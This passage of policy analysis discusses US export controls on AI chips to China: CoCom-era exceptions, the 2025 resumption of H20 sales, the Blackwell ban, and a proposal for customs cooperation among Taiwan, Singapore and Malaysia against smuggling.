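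Washington's own exceptions are another problem. CoCom members asked for thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, and when the United States asked for more, so did its allies. The Trump administration let H20 sales to China resume in 2025, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals, and has since approved sales of hundreds of thousands of stronger chips. A Malaysian prosecutor may well ask why smuggling is so serious if Washington will trade the controls away. Blackwell chips are still banned, but the ban gets harder to justify to other countries each time Washington changes which chips it allows.

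For this reason, some former officials and analysts want a new CoCom with common rules that no single member could change. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They expect that countries such as South Korea would refuse to join a group so openly aimed at China, and that the United States would then punish them for staying out.

A narrower agreement between customs services might avoid that choice. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia could warn each other of incoming suspect shipments without adopting a common policy on China. They would only need to agree that false papers are a crime, and all three already treat them as one.
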